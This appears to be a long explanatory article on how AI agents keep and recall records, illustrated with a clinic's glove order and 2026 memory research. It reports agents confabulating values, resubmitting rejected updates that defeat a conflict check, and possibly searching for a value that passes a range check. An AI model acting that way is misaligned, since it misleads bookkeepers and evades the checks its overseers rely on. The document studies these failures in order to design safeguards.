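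A script works well for changes that affect many entries in the same way, such as converting a year of prices to another currency. The model writes a program once, which makes the same change to every row and copies the rest of the data unchanged. Someone can read the program before it runs, test it on ten orders and run it again if necessary. But a mistake in it affects every row. One participant in the Hacker News discussion described a model that wrote a program to update a comment at the top of each file in a project. The program also changed all the line endings. The clinic should run such a script on a copy and compare the two versions before replacing the original.

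Some changes need both judgement and copying. Suppose the bookkeeper wants last year's 5,000 uncategorised orders split into medical supplies, office supplies and repairs. The model has to read the descriptions, but it doesn't have to write out the orders again. It can list each order number with a category, and a script can then move the rows. The model may still put a box of gloves under office supplies, but it won't miscopy the price.

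## Answering from the record

An agent can give wrong answers even when its order book is correct. The manager cut order 1187 from 40 boxes to 30 on 11 March, and the clinic's store holds both values, with the old one marked as superseded. In May the bookkeeper asks the agent, "How many boxes are on order 1187?"

The system first has to search the store. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing memory systems, describes two common ways to do this. In one, the harness searches before every turn, based on the user's message. In the other, the model decides whether to search and what to search for. Either way, the harness puts the best matches, often about ten, into the context window. The model then has to work out which ones concern order 1187 and which value is current before it answers.

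Each step can fail in its own way, and a log of the steps would look different each time:

| What went wrong | Possible answer | What is in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the entry | "I have no record of that order", or "45", taken from order 1178 | No entry for order 1187 among the search results |
| The model used an old value | "40" | Both values for order 1187 among the results, with 30 dated later |
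| The model filled a gap | "36" | No entry with 36 boxes anywhere in the results |

The answer "36" is a hallucinated recall, an answer the model presents as remembered but the record doesn't support. To tell the three cases apart, the harness has to log the search query, the entries it returned, the exact text the model received and the answer. A conversation transcript isn't enough, because in all three cases the bookkeeper sees the model state a number confidently.

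The same wrong answer can also have different causes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that their budget app works with ZephyrBank, and later that someone called Alex uses an app that works with StarlingBank. When the researchers asked which bank the user's own app worked with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answers were corrected when the researchers gave the model every relevant entry from each system's store, so those systems had a search problem. The other three needed the original messages, because their stores had lost the link between the user's app and ZephyrBank.

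In one of the search failures, the results included ZephyrBank but not the message that said whose the other app was. A log of the results can therefore contain the right value even when the search is at fault. A builder can find out whether the search or the model is at fault by giving the model the complete, correct entries by hand and asking again.

### When the search misses the entry

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traces a search failure on LongMemEval. A user asks how many different doctors they have visited. The answer is three, and the evidence is in three of 45 past conversations. A search by meaning returned ten conversations but none of those three, and the model answered that no doctor visits were recorded. When a wider search returned 16 conversations, including those three, the model answered correctly.

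An agent that answers "no record" can be as wrong as one that invents a number. If the clinic's agent wrongly reports no open glove order, someone may well place a second one.

In some systems, most wrong answers occur because a stored fact never reaches the model. The memory system in *Eywa* (2026) answered 88.2% of the LongMemEval questions correctly and got 59 wrong. In 27 of those, the search missed the fact. In another 12, the search found it but the system dropped it before assembling the final context. In 12 more, the system had never extracted the fact, and seven questions required combining several memories. In the one remaining case, the model ignored evidence it had been given.

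Searches also get worse as similar entries pile up. One of the systems in the study by Zhu and colleagues stores every message word for word, so it never loses a fact. Using gpt-6-luna, it answered 99% of simple factual questions correctly after eight sessions and 62% after 50. The questions were about facts from the first eight sessions, and later sessions added similar facts, such as an uncle's and a cousin's library membership numbers in addition to the user's. With the whole history in its context window, the same model still answered 94% correctly.

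Almost all the entries in an order book resemble each other, so a search by meaning is likely to get worse every month as more are added. A lookup by order number returns the same row no matter how many glove orders there are.

### When an old value wins

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a long list in which the same keys kept receiving new values, then asked for the latest value of each. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same key. With few updates, these tended to come from just before the latest one, but as updates increased, they came from further back, and eventually some answers were made up. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older material makes newer material harder to recall. Telling the model to ignore earlier values helps only marginally, according to *Learning to Forget* (2026).

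Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Each of 46 categories, such as "visual art", got a value, such as "impressionism", that later lines replaced. The models named the latest value 94% of the time on average when each category had appeared three times, and 3% of the time when each had appeared 300 times. Of the errors in this test, 56% were an earlier value from the same category, about 43% were a failure to give any value, and only 0.2% were values that appeared nowhere in the list.

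Scores varied widely between models. On a measure that combines all difficulty levels, with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 and the reasoning model o1 scored 22. Yet o1 was the best at recalling the first value of each category, so builders can't assume that a model that remembers old values well will also pick the current one.

Newer models still have some of this weakness. Zhu and colleagues gave gpt-6-luna complete histories of 200 sessions in which some facts kept changing. It named the current value 94% of the time for facts with six versions and 83% of the time for facts with 30.

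Order 1187 has had only two quantities, so it isn't at much risk from this. But the number of boxes in the storeroom may change every working day, which makes about 250 versions a year, and the agent shouldn't have to search through them for today's count.

Even a few versions of a fact can cause errors when an answer depends on several facts. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (August 2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 LongMemEval questions, along with all the conversations needed to answer them. The model didn't have to search for anything, but it still failed 36 questions. Judges from two model families attributed 16 of the failures to "state drift", where the model used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts it had been given. Drift accounted for 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combined several conversations, but only two of the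 eight on questions about a single updated fact.

The figure of 16 is uncertain. When GPT-4o repeated the sorting, it agreed fairly weakly with the original judge on what counted as drift (0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Human annotators who disagreed with the judge found less drift, so about 5% of the 306 questions is best read as an upper limit. Letting the model reason at length before answering didn't help in a small test of 50 questions.

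Fan and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, StateMemBench, from invented conversations that contain traps. In one type, someone calculates one number from another, the input later changes, and nobody gives the new result. The sign-off status of order 1187 would be such a trap if the agent stored it instead of having code compute it. With the full conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the questions correctly and gave the trap answer 64% of the time.

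One remedy is for the model to write out the history of a value before it answers, for example "40 boxes on 9 March, 30 boxes from 11 March, so the current value is 30". This raised scores on samples of 60 StateMemBench questions by 32 to 67 percentage points, depending on the memory system and the model. Part of that gain came from taking notes at all, since the gain over notes of equal length without the history was smaller, at 15 to 32 points. The instructions targeted the same kinds of error as the traps, so the gain on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

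Another remedy is to remove old values before the model sees them. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that compares similar messages from different dates and asks a model whether they give different values for the same thing. If they do, the system drops the earlier message. The clinic doesn't need a model for this, because code can filter out the superseded rows.

### When the model fills a gap

*Conversational Hallucination Drift* (Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, ICML 2026) divides memory errors into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Three people labelled the results for all 500 LongMemEval questions and agreed closely. Omission here means truthfully reporting that the search found nothing, whereas earlier sections used the word for a detail missing from a stored entry. Confabulations occurred even when the correct answer was already in the model's context. Better search should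 therefore reduce omissions but won't necessarily stop a model from making things up.

The system, based on the model Qwen3-32B, answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly. Distinguishing omission from confabulation is useful for anyone reading logs, but results from such a weak system are a poor guide to how often each error occurs today.

An agent may fill a gap in its record with a real value that belongs to something else. In one case that Zhu and colleagues followed, a user says once that they are loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence, and an agent running on gpt-4o-mini saves this in its notebook. Later the agent deletes 86 notes, including this one, in a single update. When asked about the brand at sessions 25 and 30, it says it has no such information. By session 35 the notebook contains notes about other people's cosmetics, and the agent names a colleague's brand. From session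 40 on, it names a roommate's.

This is a single case with an old model, but it shows why one test of whether an agent admits ignorance isn't enough. The clinic's agent might correctly say that the quantity is missing when 1187 is the only glove order on file. Six months later, with 20 similar orders on file, it might answer "40" because most of the others are for 40 boxes. The clinic should repeat the test as more records are added.

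### Running totals and files left unread

Zhu and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure how well agents keep performing after their first day in use. They tested 14 models in simulated deployments of eight to 200 sessions. Two of the results directly concern record-keeping.

In one scenario, an assistant had to keep track of a budget while the user reported changes to it. As with the monthly books, one missed change makes every later total wrong. If the clinic's agent misses the cut to order 1187, its figure for the year's spending on gloves stays €143.50 too high. Larger models weren't consistently better at this. Budgets were typically a few hundred dollars, and the average error was 64 with Qwen3-14B and 227 with GPT-4o. More careful summaries didn't reliably help either.

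A later version of the study tested counting by asking how many values a fact had had. With the full history in view, gpt-6-luna answered correctly 92% of the time when there were six values, but only 6% of the time when there were 30. Code that counts rows in a table doesn't lose accuracy as the count grows.

The other result concerns agents that kept their own files. In all seven set-ups, the files were more accurate than the answers the agents gave from them:

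| Model | Accuracy of the files | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The agents opened their files when asked a question, but they looked up more before correct answers than before wrong ones. When the researchers forced Opus 4.7 to reread its files first, the gap closed. An auditor who finds a sample of the clinic's files in order still doesn't know whether the agent's answers are right, so the clinic should test both the files and the answers.

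### Scores on long-memory benchmarks

The best published results on LongMemEval are now close to the maximum. Chanhnourack's system got 479 of the 500 questions right in one run and 475 in another, and the reported score for a system called Chronos is 478. These differences are too small to rank the systems. When the same judge model graded the 479-point run again, three of the grades changed.

Such scores also depend heavily on the model that reads the search results. With the same retrieved text, Chanhnourack's scores ranged from 93 to 479 depending on the model and its set-up. He had used all 500 questions during development, so the system would probably do worse on new ones.

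Goel and colleagues compared memory systems under more equal conditions in November 2026. Every system used the same instructions and the same model, gpt-5.6-luna with reasoning turned off. Their benchmarks included STALE, which tests whether an agent detects when earlier information is no longer true.

| Memory system | LongMemEval | BEAM (1 million tokens) | STALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.8% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
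| Recent history in the context | 51.0% | 29.9% | 69.8% |
| Letta | 54.6% | 45.9% | 36.4% |
| Mem0 | 71.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.2% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| MilaMem | 73.2% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

No system did best on all three. Putting the recent history into the context gave the best result on STALE, probably because the model could see both the old statement and the new one. On the longer BEAM conversations, it gave the worst result of any memory method. Each figure comes from a single run, and a small model judged the answers, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

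Mem0 scored 71.0%, far below the 93.4% reported for its newer version. Goel and colleagues describe the older design, which updates and deletes entries. Their model, instructions and judge may also have lowered the score. A builder who sees a high score in a product announcement will probably get a different one with their own set-up.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of work records instead of chats. Its 451 questions cover what an agent should have learned from using websites, with up to 115 million tokens of past tasks to draw on. The best system stored those records as plain files and had a coding agent search them with the help of notes and scripts. It got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for the best conventional search index. The coding agent Codex got 69.3% without the notes and scripts, but it took about three minutes per question. That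 is slow for a simple question like "how many boxes?" but acceptable for an auditor's question that no field in the order book covers.

All of these tests grade an agent's answers. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces MERIT, which grades the agent's actions instead. Its harder tasks check whether the agent acts on the latest value. This test matters more for the clinic, because an agent could report 30 boxes to the bookkeeper and still pay for 40.

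### Questions whose right answer is "not recorded"

Of the 500 LongMemEval questions, 30 have no answer in the history, and the system should decline to answer them. A system that never declines could still score 94%, so a high total is weak evidence that it can tell when the history has no answer. A system that always declined would score 6%, which is close to what Goel and colleagues measured for a system with no memory. Most of that system's points probably came from declining.

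These answers can also be hard to judge. When Chanhnourack had a second model grade his best run, the two judges disagreed on seven answers, five of them to unanswerable questions. Anyone comparing products would benefit from asking for separate results on unanswerable questions and reading some of the answers.

LongMemEval-V2 and STALE include questions that contain a false assumption. In STALE, the assumption used to be true. If the bookkeeper asks, "When do the 40 boxes on order 1187 arrive?", giving only the date would be misleading, even if the date were right. The agent should say that the order is now for 30 boxes. Questions like this can mislead an agent even when its stored records are correct, unlike HaluMem's traps, which target the writing of entries.

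### Reading order 1187 back

The clinic can prevent most of these errors by having the agent look up the order every time someone asks for an exact value, even if the quantity is already in its context. That copy may come from an old summary, or from a search the agent made before the manager cut the order. If the question contains an order number, the harness can do the lookup itself, so the model doesn't have to decide whether one is necessary.

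Code should then put the value into the answer. The model can write "Order 1187 is for [quantity] boxes", and the harness replaces the placeholder with the number from the database. The model could still look up the wrong order or the wrong field, but it can't turn 30 into 13 or 36. If the clinic wants the model to write freely, the harness can at least check that every number in the answer appears in the retrieved row. That check would stop "40" only if the lookup leaves out superseded rows.

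The answer should also show its source, for example: "30 boxes. Changed from 40 on 11 March, recorded on 12 March from the manager's message." A bookkeeper with an invoice for 40 boxes can then see what probably happened. Code should supply the source too, because models are unreliable when they describe their own records. Goel and colleagues had agents report what their memory held on a topic, where that information came from and whether it was still current. The best system scored 84.0% and the worst 65.9%.

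Having a second model check every answer can make a system less accurate. Chanhnourack tested such a checker, and it corrected three wrong answers but changed 11 of 58 correct ones to wrong ones. If a system answers 475 of 500 questions correctly, a checker with that error rate would make about 90 correct answers wrong and could fix at most 25.

Finally, the agent needs permission to say that something isn't recorded. The answering prompt in *CALM* (2026) warns the model that some questions may have no answer, forbids guessing and tells it to state when information is unavailable. A prompt like this is worth having, but it leaves the model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. For an order book, code can make that judgment by returning a different message in each case:

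- There is no order 1187.
- Order 1187 exists, but its quantity is blank.
- The lookup failed, so the agent doesn't know.

When a lookup fails, the agent should pass the message on unchanged. If it reports "there is no such order" instead, the clinic may end up with 60 boxes of gloves.

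## Dividing the work between a database and a model

Many of the remedies so far give code a task that the model used to do, such as computing a total, finding the right row or putting a quantity into an answer. Together they form a design in which ordinary software stores the record and the model only interprets it. The design is based on event sourcing, an established idea in software engineering in which the system keeps a list of everything that happened and computes the current state from it.

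### From an email to an answer

When an email arrives, the harness saves it unchanged, with a number and a time, before any model reads it. *Eywa* calls this principle "evidence before belief". If the model later misreads the email, the original is still there.

The model then reads the email and proposes a typed operation, which is a change from a short fixed list, with named fields. For an order book, the list might include creating an order, changing a quantity, changing a price, recording a delivery, canceling an order, and correcting an earlier event. It has no operation for setting a total, so the model can't store a wrong one. *ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system for software projects in which agents can only submit such proposals and have no permission to write to the project or its log.

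Software can force a model's output into the right format, but *ESAA-Security* (2026) points out that a format doesn't define how the record may change from one step to the next. Code must also check that the quantity is a whole number in a sensible range, that this session is allowed to change orders, and that the order hasn't changed since the model read it. It then confirms that the quoted words appear in the email and include the number. Limiting who can write to the record also makes it harder for an attacker to plant false entries through an email or a web page.

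If the proposal passes, code adds an event to the append-only log. In *L3M* (2026), only one process writes to the log, while people, models and tools post messages to its queue. The process stores each decision before starting the action it allows, so it can continue from the log after a crash.

Fixed code then goes through the events in order and computes the derived view, a table of current values. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which replaying the log always produces the same state. ESAA also computes a hash of the table, a short value that changes if anything in the table changes. If someone edits the table directly, its hash no longer matches the hash of a table recomputed from the log. Search indexes can work like derived views too. In Eywa, an SQLite database is authoritative, and the system rebuilds the search index if it no longer matches the database.

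To answer a question about an order, the agent looks it up by number in the derived view, and the harness puts the value into the reply. The agent shouldn't search the log for current values, because in the TEPA experiments an append-only memory whose entries were all searchable did worse than no memory.

Three tables are enough for the clinic:

| Table | Columns | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | number, time received, sender, full text | The harness, on arrival |
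| Events | number, time recorded, true from, order, operation, new values, source, quoted words, model and session, person | The code that commits proposals |
| Orders (derived view) | order, version, supplier, product, quantity, price, total, needs sign-off, amount signed for | Fixed code, from the events |

### Order 1187, from first entry to 30 boxes

On Monday 9 March the supplier sends a quote: "Gloves, 40 boxes at €14.35 each." The harness saves it as source 301. The agent proposes to create order 1187 with 40 boxes at €14.53. The price is a valid amount and within the usual range for gloves, but it doesn't appear in the quote, so code rejects the proposal and returns "price 14.53 not found in source 301". The agent tries again with €14.35, and the proposal passes. The derived view shows a total of €574.00 and that the order needs sign-off.

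On Tuesday the manager approves €574.00 on a screen that only she can use, and the order goes out. Her approval never goes through the model, so the model can't change "needs sign-off" to "signed off".

On Thursday the manager writes, "Rang the supplier last night, gloves are down to 30 boxes." The clinic has two open glove orders. The agent picks the wrong one and proposes cutting order 1178 from 45 boxes to 30. The number is in range and appears in the message, the manager is allowed to change orders, and the version is current. The proposal passes every check, so the log now records a change to the wrong order.

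The harness confirms every change to the person who asked for it, so the manager sees "Order 1178 changed from 45 boxes to 30" and notices the error. She replies that she meant 1187, and the agent proposes restoring 1178 to 45 boxes and changing 1187 to 30.

| Event | Recorded | Order | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | 1187 | Created: 40 boxes at €14.35 | Supplier's quote |
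| 2 | 10 March | 1187 | Signed off for €574.00 | Approval screen |
| 3 | 10 March | 1187 | Sent to supplier | Harness |
| 4 | 12 March | 1178 | 45 boxes cut to 30 | Manager's message |
| 5 | 12 March | 1178 | Event 4 corrected, back to 45 boxes | Manager's reply |
| 6 | 12 March | 1187 | 40 boxes cut to 30, true from 11 March | Manager's message and reply |

The derived view now shows 30 boxes and €430.50 for order 1187. Event 4 stays in the log, so an auditor can see what went wrong and how long the error lasted.

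If the manager had ignored the confirmation, the database would have preserved the wrong entry exactly. A stricter check could have rejected the entry by requiring the order number to appear in the quoted words, but then the agent would have to ask her which order she means every time she writes "the gloves". The extra question is probably worthwhile for changes to orders that have already gone out.

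Each part of the design has a similar gap between what it guarantees and what the clinic would like it to guarantee:

| Part | What it guarantees | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Saved source text | Anyone can reread the original | That the sender was right |
| Typed operation | Only changes of a known kind reach the store | That the model chose the right one |
| Checks | The value has the right type and range, and occurs in the source | That it belongs to this order |
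| Append-only log | No old value disappears | That the events happened |
| Derived view | The same log always gives the same table | That the formula is right |
| Lookup and placeholder | The reader gets the stored value | That the model looked up the right row |

### Facts in a prompt, in a summary and in a database

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested the storage half of this design. They invented thousands of facts about drugs, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to a certain target, and compared several ways of storing them. Their own method stores each fact as a "Knowledge Object" with a subject, a predicate, a value and a source. Code turns the subject and predicate into a key. To answer a question, a small model identifies its subject and predicate, the database returns the fact stored under that key, and a larger model phrases the answer.

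With all the facts in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly at every size up to 7,000 facts, which nearly filled its 200,000-token context window. At 8,000 facts, the prompt no longer fit. The keyed store scored 100% at every size up to 10,000 facts.

Compaction reduced accuracy far more than a long prompt did. Zahn and Chana had the model summarise 2,000 facts in about 3,000 characters and then asked it 20 questions. It answered 40% correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 60%, so it never gave a wrong value. The 40% is hard to believe, because the summary had room for only one and a half characters per fact. In another test in the paper, Sonnet 4.5 answered only 25% correctly when the summary was half as long as the original, and none when it was a fifth as long. Compaction clearly loses most of the facts, but these tests don't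 give a reliable figure for the exact share.

Summarizing also lost instructions. The researchers scattered 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries where three is usual, through a long conversation. On average, 91% remained after the first summary, 62% after the second and 46% after the third.

Like the keyed store, an ordinary search by meaning got around the limit of the context window and scored 100% at every size. But when documents came in groups of four that differed in little more than a number, the search put the right one first only 20% of the time. Matching on keys as well raised this to 100%. Purchase orders are much like those documents, so the result favours keys for the clinic.

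However, when a question used unusual wording, the small model sometimes produced a key that didn't match the stored one, and the lookup failed in 20% of cases. An order number avoids this problem because there is only one way to write it.

The 100% result shows that a database returns what is stored in it. It doesn't show that a model can fill a database correctly from emails, because the facts in the test were already structured. Each key also had a single value that never changed. Without the log underneath the database, a clinic's cut to 30 boxes would overwrite the earlier figure of 40.

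### Checks at the point of writing

The other half of the design is getting the right facts into the store. Much of the recent research on this is about write gates, which accept or reject proposed memory entries.

Lam and colleagues propose one of the most complete versions, the Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM) framework. It pairs a memory that the agent can change with a log that nobody can. A write gate compares each proposed update ΔM with a set of protected core facts M_core, and admits it only if

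ΔM and M_core don't contradict each other

A second gate filters what the agent reads by source, age and access rights. The paper only proposes this design and leaves others to test its three hypotheses: that the gates limit drift, that access rules reduce leaks between users, and that the checks slow down writing.

The paper also warns that the write gate may reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. This would happen constantly in an order book. "Order 1187 is for 30 boxes" contradicts "order 1187 is for 40 boxes", so if the quantity were a protected fact, the gate would block the manager's cut. A typed operation solves this, since "change the quantity from 40 to 30" is consistent with the old value and depends on it.

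Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, built a gate that uses a simple rule and no model. The quoted passage must occur in the source, and every word of the new value must occur in that passage in the same order. They tested the rule on 60 correct entries and 179 wrong ones, which they made by inserting a negation, reordering words or substituting words from elsewhere. The rule accepted all the correct entries and rejected all the wrong ones. A model judging the same entries accepted 72 of the wrong ones.

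The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because all three kinds of error break the rule by construction. The rule doesn't catch an entry that leaves out important words. For example, it would accept the entry that turned the manager's thinking aloud into policy, because the words "reorder gloves in March" occur in that order in "I may reorder gloves in March if the flu season drags on". Cui and colleagues say that the check establishes consistency with the cited source, not truth.

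Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, rely on a model instead. It rates five times, from 0 to 1, how well the context supports a new fact, and the gate admits the fact if the average is at least 0.7. Half of the proposed facts in their tests had one detail changed. Their percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Test | Wrong facts admitted | Correct facts admitted | Wrong share of the new entries |
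|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo conversations | 15 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Multi-Session Chat conversations | 22 of 41 | 38 of 41 | 36.7% |
| Short synthetic texts | 12 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1.2% |

The gate worked very well on short, clear texts. On real conversations, it either rejected many correct facts or admitted about half of the wrong ones, even though the researchers had already put the correct facts in the memory it consulted. Model checkers in *Memory Is a Derivation* also admitted most of the unsupported entries. A supplier's quote is closer to the short texts than to a chat between friends, so the clinic might see better results, but it would have to test that.

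Eywa uses code to check the facts a model proposes. Before the model sees a message, a program marks the dates, amounts, identifiers and quoted phrases in it. When the model proposes a fact, code checks these values against the source, along with the subject, the overlap in wording, and any negation or uncertainty. In one audit, the code rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, most often for too little overlap or an invented value. The audit doesn't include a count of the wrong facts the code accepted. About two thirds of the proposed facts contained no exact value, so the strictest check didn't apply to them. Nearly every field in an order book is an exact value, so this kind of check is much more useful there than in a chat.

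*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemIR, a system that limits what each entry may be used for. MemIR stores original passages, search cues such as names and dates, and claims as separate types. Only claims count as facts, and every claim must link to a passage that supports it. On the version of BEAM with histories of 100,000 tokens, MemIR scored 48.3, against 40.7 for the next best system. It also scored higher on questions with no answer (37.5 against 25.0). These results compare whole systems with different search methods, so the types may not explain all of the gain.

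An agent can also bypass a gate unintentionally. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different system from MemTxn, gives each agent a snapshot of the memory and rejects its update to a value if that value has changed since the snapshot. But after a rejection, some agents resubmitted the rejected value in a new transaction. The new snapshot already included the other change, so the system no longer detected a conflict. With three of the five models tested, this defeated the check entirely.

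The version numbers on order 1187 have the same weakness, because an agent could read the new number and send its old "40 boxes" again. This mistake is less likely if each operation changes a single field, since an agent changing the delivery date then has no reason to send the quantity.

### Keeping data out of the model's output

Typed operations limit what a model writes to the store, and a related technique does the same for what the model has to write when it works with a lot of data.

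In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put a long input into a variable in a Python session instead of the model's context window. The model receives only the length of the text, a short sample and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code to search, split and process the text, and the code can call another model on each piece. The code stores the results in new variables. At the end, the model can name a variable as its answer, and the program returns the contents without the model writing them out.

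Suppose the bookkeeper wants a spreadsheet of last year's 5,000 orders, grouped by supplier. The model can write a query and a few lines of code that save the result, so it doesn't have to retype the prices and risk the copying errors that Haque and colleagues measured.

A harness can encourage this way of working by showing the model only part of any long output. The harness in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) cuts off a code block's printed output after 20,000 characters, and the instructions tell the model to pass slices of the data to another model call instead of printing them whole.

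The published tests measure correct answers rather than exact copying. On questions that required using nearly every line of a 131,000-token list, GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the list directly, 46.0 with compaction and 56.0 as a recursive language model. On questions about pairs of entries, it scored 58.0 as a recursive model and 0.1 with either of the other methods. The recursive model cost about three times as much per question as direct reading on the first task and twice as much on the second.

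Much of the benefit probably comes from keeping the data outside the context window. OpenCode, the coding agent from the compaction tests, scored 94.0 on a document search task when the data was in a file and 0 when it was in the prompt. The recursive model scored 91.3. A clinic therefore doesn't need a special system, because an agent that can run queries and save the results to a file already has the main advantage.

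Code can still select the wrong rows, and when it calls a model to categorise each order, the categories can be wrong. The clinic should give such programs read-only access to the order book. Otherwise a single line of code could change 5,000 orders, bypassing all the checks.

### When the schema has no field for it

The most common objection to this design is that nobody can foresee everything worth recording. Suppose the supplier starts charging a refundable deposit of €20 per pallet. The schema has no field for a deposit, so the agent has to leave it out, put it in a free-text note or include it in the price.

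A store that held only the extracted fields would lose the deposit. The clinic still has the June emails, so it can add a field in July and have the model reread them. *Eywa* also argues for keeping the original text, and treats the extracted facts as an index to it, not as the memory itself. For some kinds of question, its system also searches the original messages, so it can find details that no extracted fact contains. MemIR can't do this, because it discards any passage its search finds that isn't linked to a claim.

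Going back through old emails is another round of extraction, with its own mistakes, and it doesn't recover a deposit agreed over the phone. It is better to notice the gap early, which the clinic can do by adding one more operation, "this fits no field", that saves the passage and flags it for a person. If ten of the passages flagged in June contain the word "deposit", the clinic should add a column for deposits.

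The agent could also add the column itself. Lam and colleagues describe ChatDB, a 2023 system in which the agent defines new tables as it needs them. This is faster, but one session might create a "deposit" column and another a "pallet fee" column for the same charge, and neither column would give the right total.

### Time, tokens and blocked work

The extra tokens cost little. Dos Santos Filho estimates that the fixed format and its instructions add 200 to 500 tokens per model call. If the clinic's 5,000 orders lead to 15,000 proposals a year, that is at most 7.5 million tokens. Li and colleagues report up to 14% more tokens than the most expensive alternative they tested. A model check takes longer than a check in code, but Zhang and Li measured only about a third of a second per fact, or under 30 milliseconds for a version that queries the model once.

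The design saves money on lookups. Zahn and Chana put the cost of a question at $0.57 with 7,000 facts in the prompt and $0.002 with the keyed store. For the first figure, they assume that the model processes all the facts afresh for every question, so discounts for repeated prompts would narrow the gap.

Checks that block correct work are a more serious problem. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 recorded failures of a commercial system in which agents write and repair software. In 12 of them, a check rejected the agent's correct work. In the worst case, the system had misdiagnosed a fault and let the agent read and change only the wrong files. The agent took 107 turns, and the system accepted none of its changes.

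The clinic's range check could easily end up rejecting correct orders, for example if it allows glove prices up to €20 and a shortage pushes them to €22. The agent may then give up or look for a price that passes. After a second rejection, the harness should therefore send the proposal to a person who can override the check, and log any override.

Retries can also create duplicates. If the agent's connection fails just after code has committed an order, the agent may send the same proposal again and order another 40 boxes. The platform in *Agent Mesh* prevents this for one kind of action by giving each action a unique key, and the database rejects a second entry with the same key. Shaikh and colleagues found that the platform lacked this protection for several other kinds of action, including database writes and calls to model providers.

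The ESAA paper also reports figures on rejections, from two software projects. One had 9 tasks and the other had 50, of which 31 were finished when the paper was written. The checks rejected nothing in either project. This suggests that current models can keep to a format, but it doesn't show whether the checks would catch an error.

### If models get better

The strongest argument against the design is that better models with longer context windows may make it unnecessary. The evidence partly supports this. Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, read values from a nearly full context window almost without error. The clinic's 5,000 orders for a year, at 50 tokens each, come to 250,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token window.

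Zahn and Chana reply that a longer window makes each question slower and more expensive, that long-running agents eventually fill any window, and that a new session starts with an empty one. These are good reasons to store the orders outside the window, but weaker reasons to use typed operations and checks, since a sufficiently careful model could keep the orders in a text file.

With GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, MemTX did no better than the best rival system on the main set of 90 tasks, scoring 0.756 against 0.778. But in a quarter of 24 simulated refund cases, the rival system made an irreversible payment based on a wrong value, while MemTX never did. This suggests that a capable model can score well on average and still act on a wrong entry. Li and colleagues designed both the system and the test, so someone else needs to repeat the experiment.

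Better models should also make fewer wrong proposals, and the clinic will be able to see this in the log. If the source check hasn't rejected a wrong price for a year, the clinic can consider removing it, although it adds almost no overhead. The reasons for version numbers and an append-only log don't depend on how often the model is wrong. Agents that never make a mistake can still overwrite each other's updates, and an auditor will still want to know that the manager once signed for €574.00.

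## Checking the records and repairing errors

Suppose the clinic's agent has kept the order book for a year, and an auditor who had no part in building the system has to decide whether the clinic can trust it. The auditor has to compare the book with something else, because an order for 13 boxes looks as plausible as one for 30, and reading through the orders won't help much. The auditor should start with the comparisons that code can make for every order.

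### Checks that code can run

Code can check that the order book is internally consistent, meaning that each total equals the quantity times the price, no order number is missing or repeated, and every order above €500 has a signature for at least that amount. But an agent can make the book consistent by inventing an entry, as in the earlier accounting example, so the auditor should also list all adjustments and discounts and look up the source of each one.

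If the clinic keeps an append-only log, code can rebuild the table of current orders from the first event and compare it with the table in use. A difference means someone has edited the table directly or the code has changed. The auditor can also rebuild the table as it stood on 31 March and compare it with a copy the clinic exported that day, which would show whether anyone has changed past events. The tables can still match if an order was recorded incorrectly in the log.

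To find wrong orders, the auditor needs records that somebody else keeps. The supplier's monthly statement lists what the clinic ordered and owes, and the bank statement shows what the clinic paid. The auditor has to check the book against these statements and the statements against the book. An order that appears only in the book may be invented or just too recent to be on the supplier's statement. If an order appears only on the supplier's statement, it was left out of the book, which can be easy to miss when checking the book alone.

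The statement should come straight from the supplier, since an agent that fetches and summarises it could repeat its own mistake. Auditors of listed American companies follow a similar principle. *AS 2310*, a standard from their US regulator, the PCAOB, covers evidence from "a knowledgeable external source". The PCAOB requires auditors to get confirmation of cash held by a third party or read that party's records directly.

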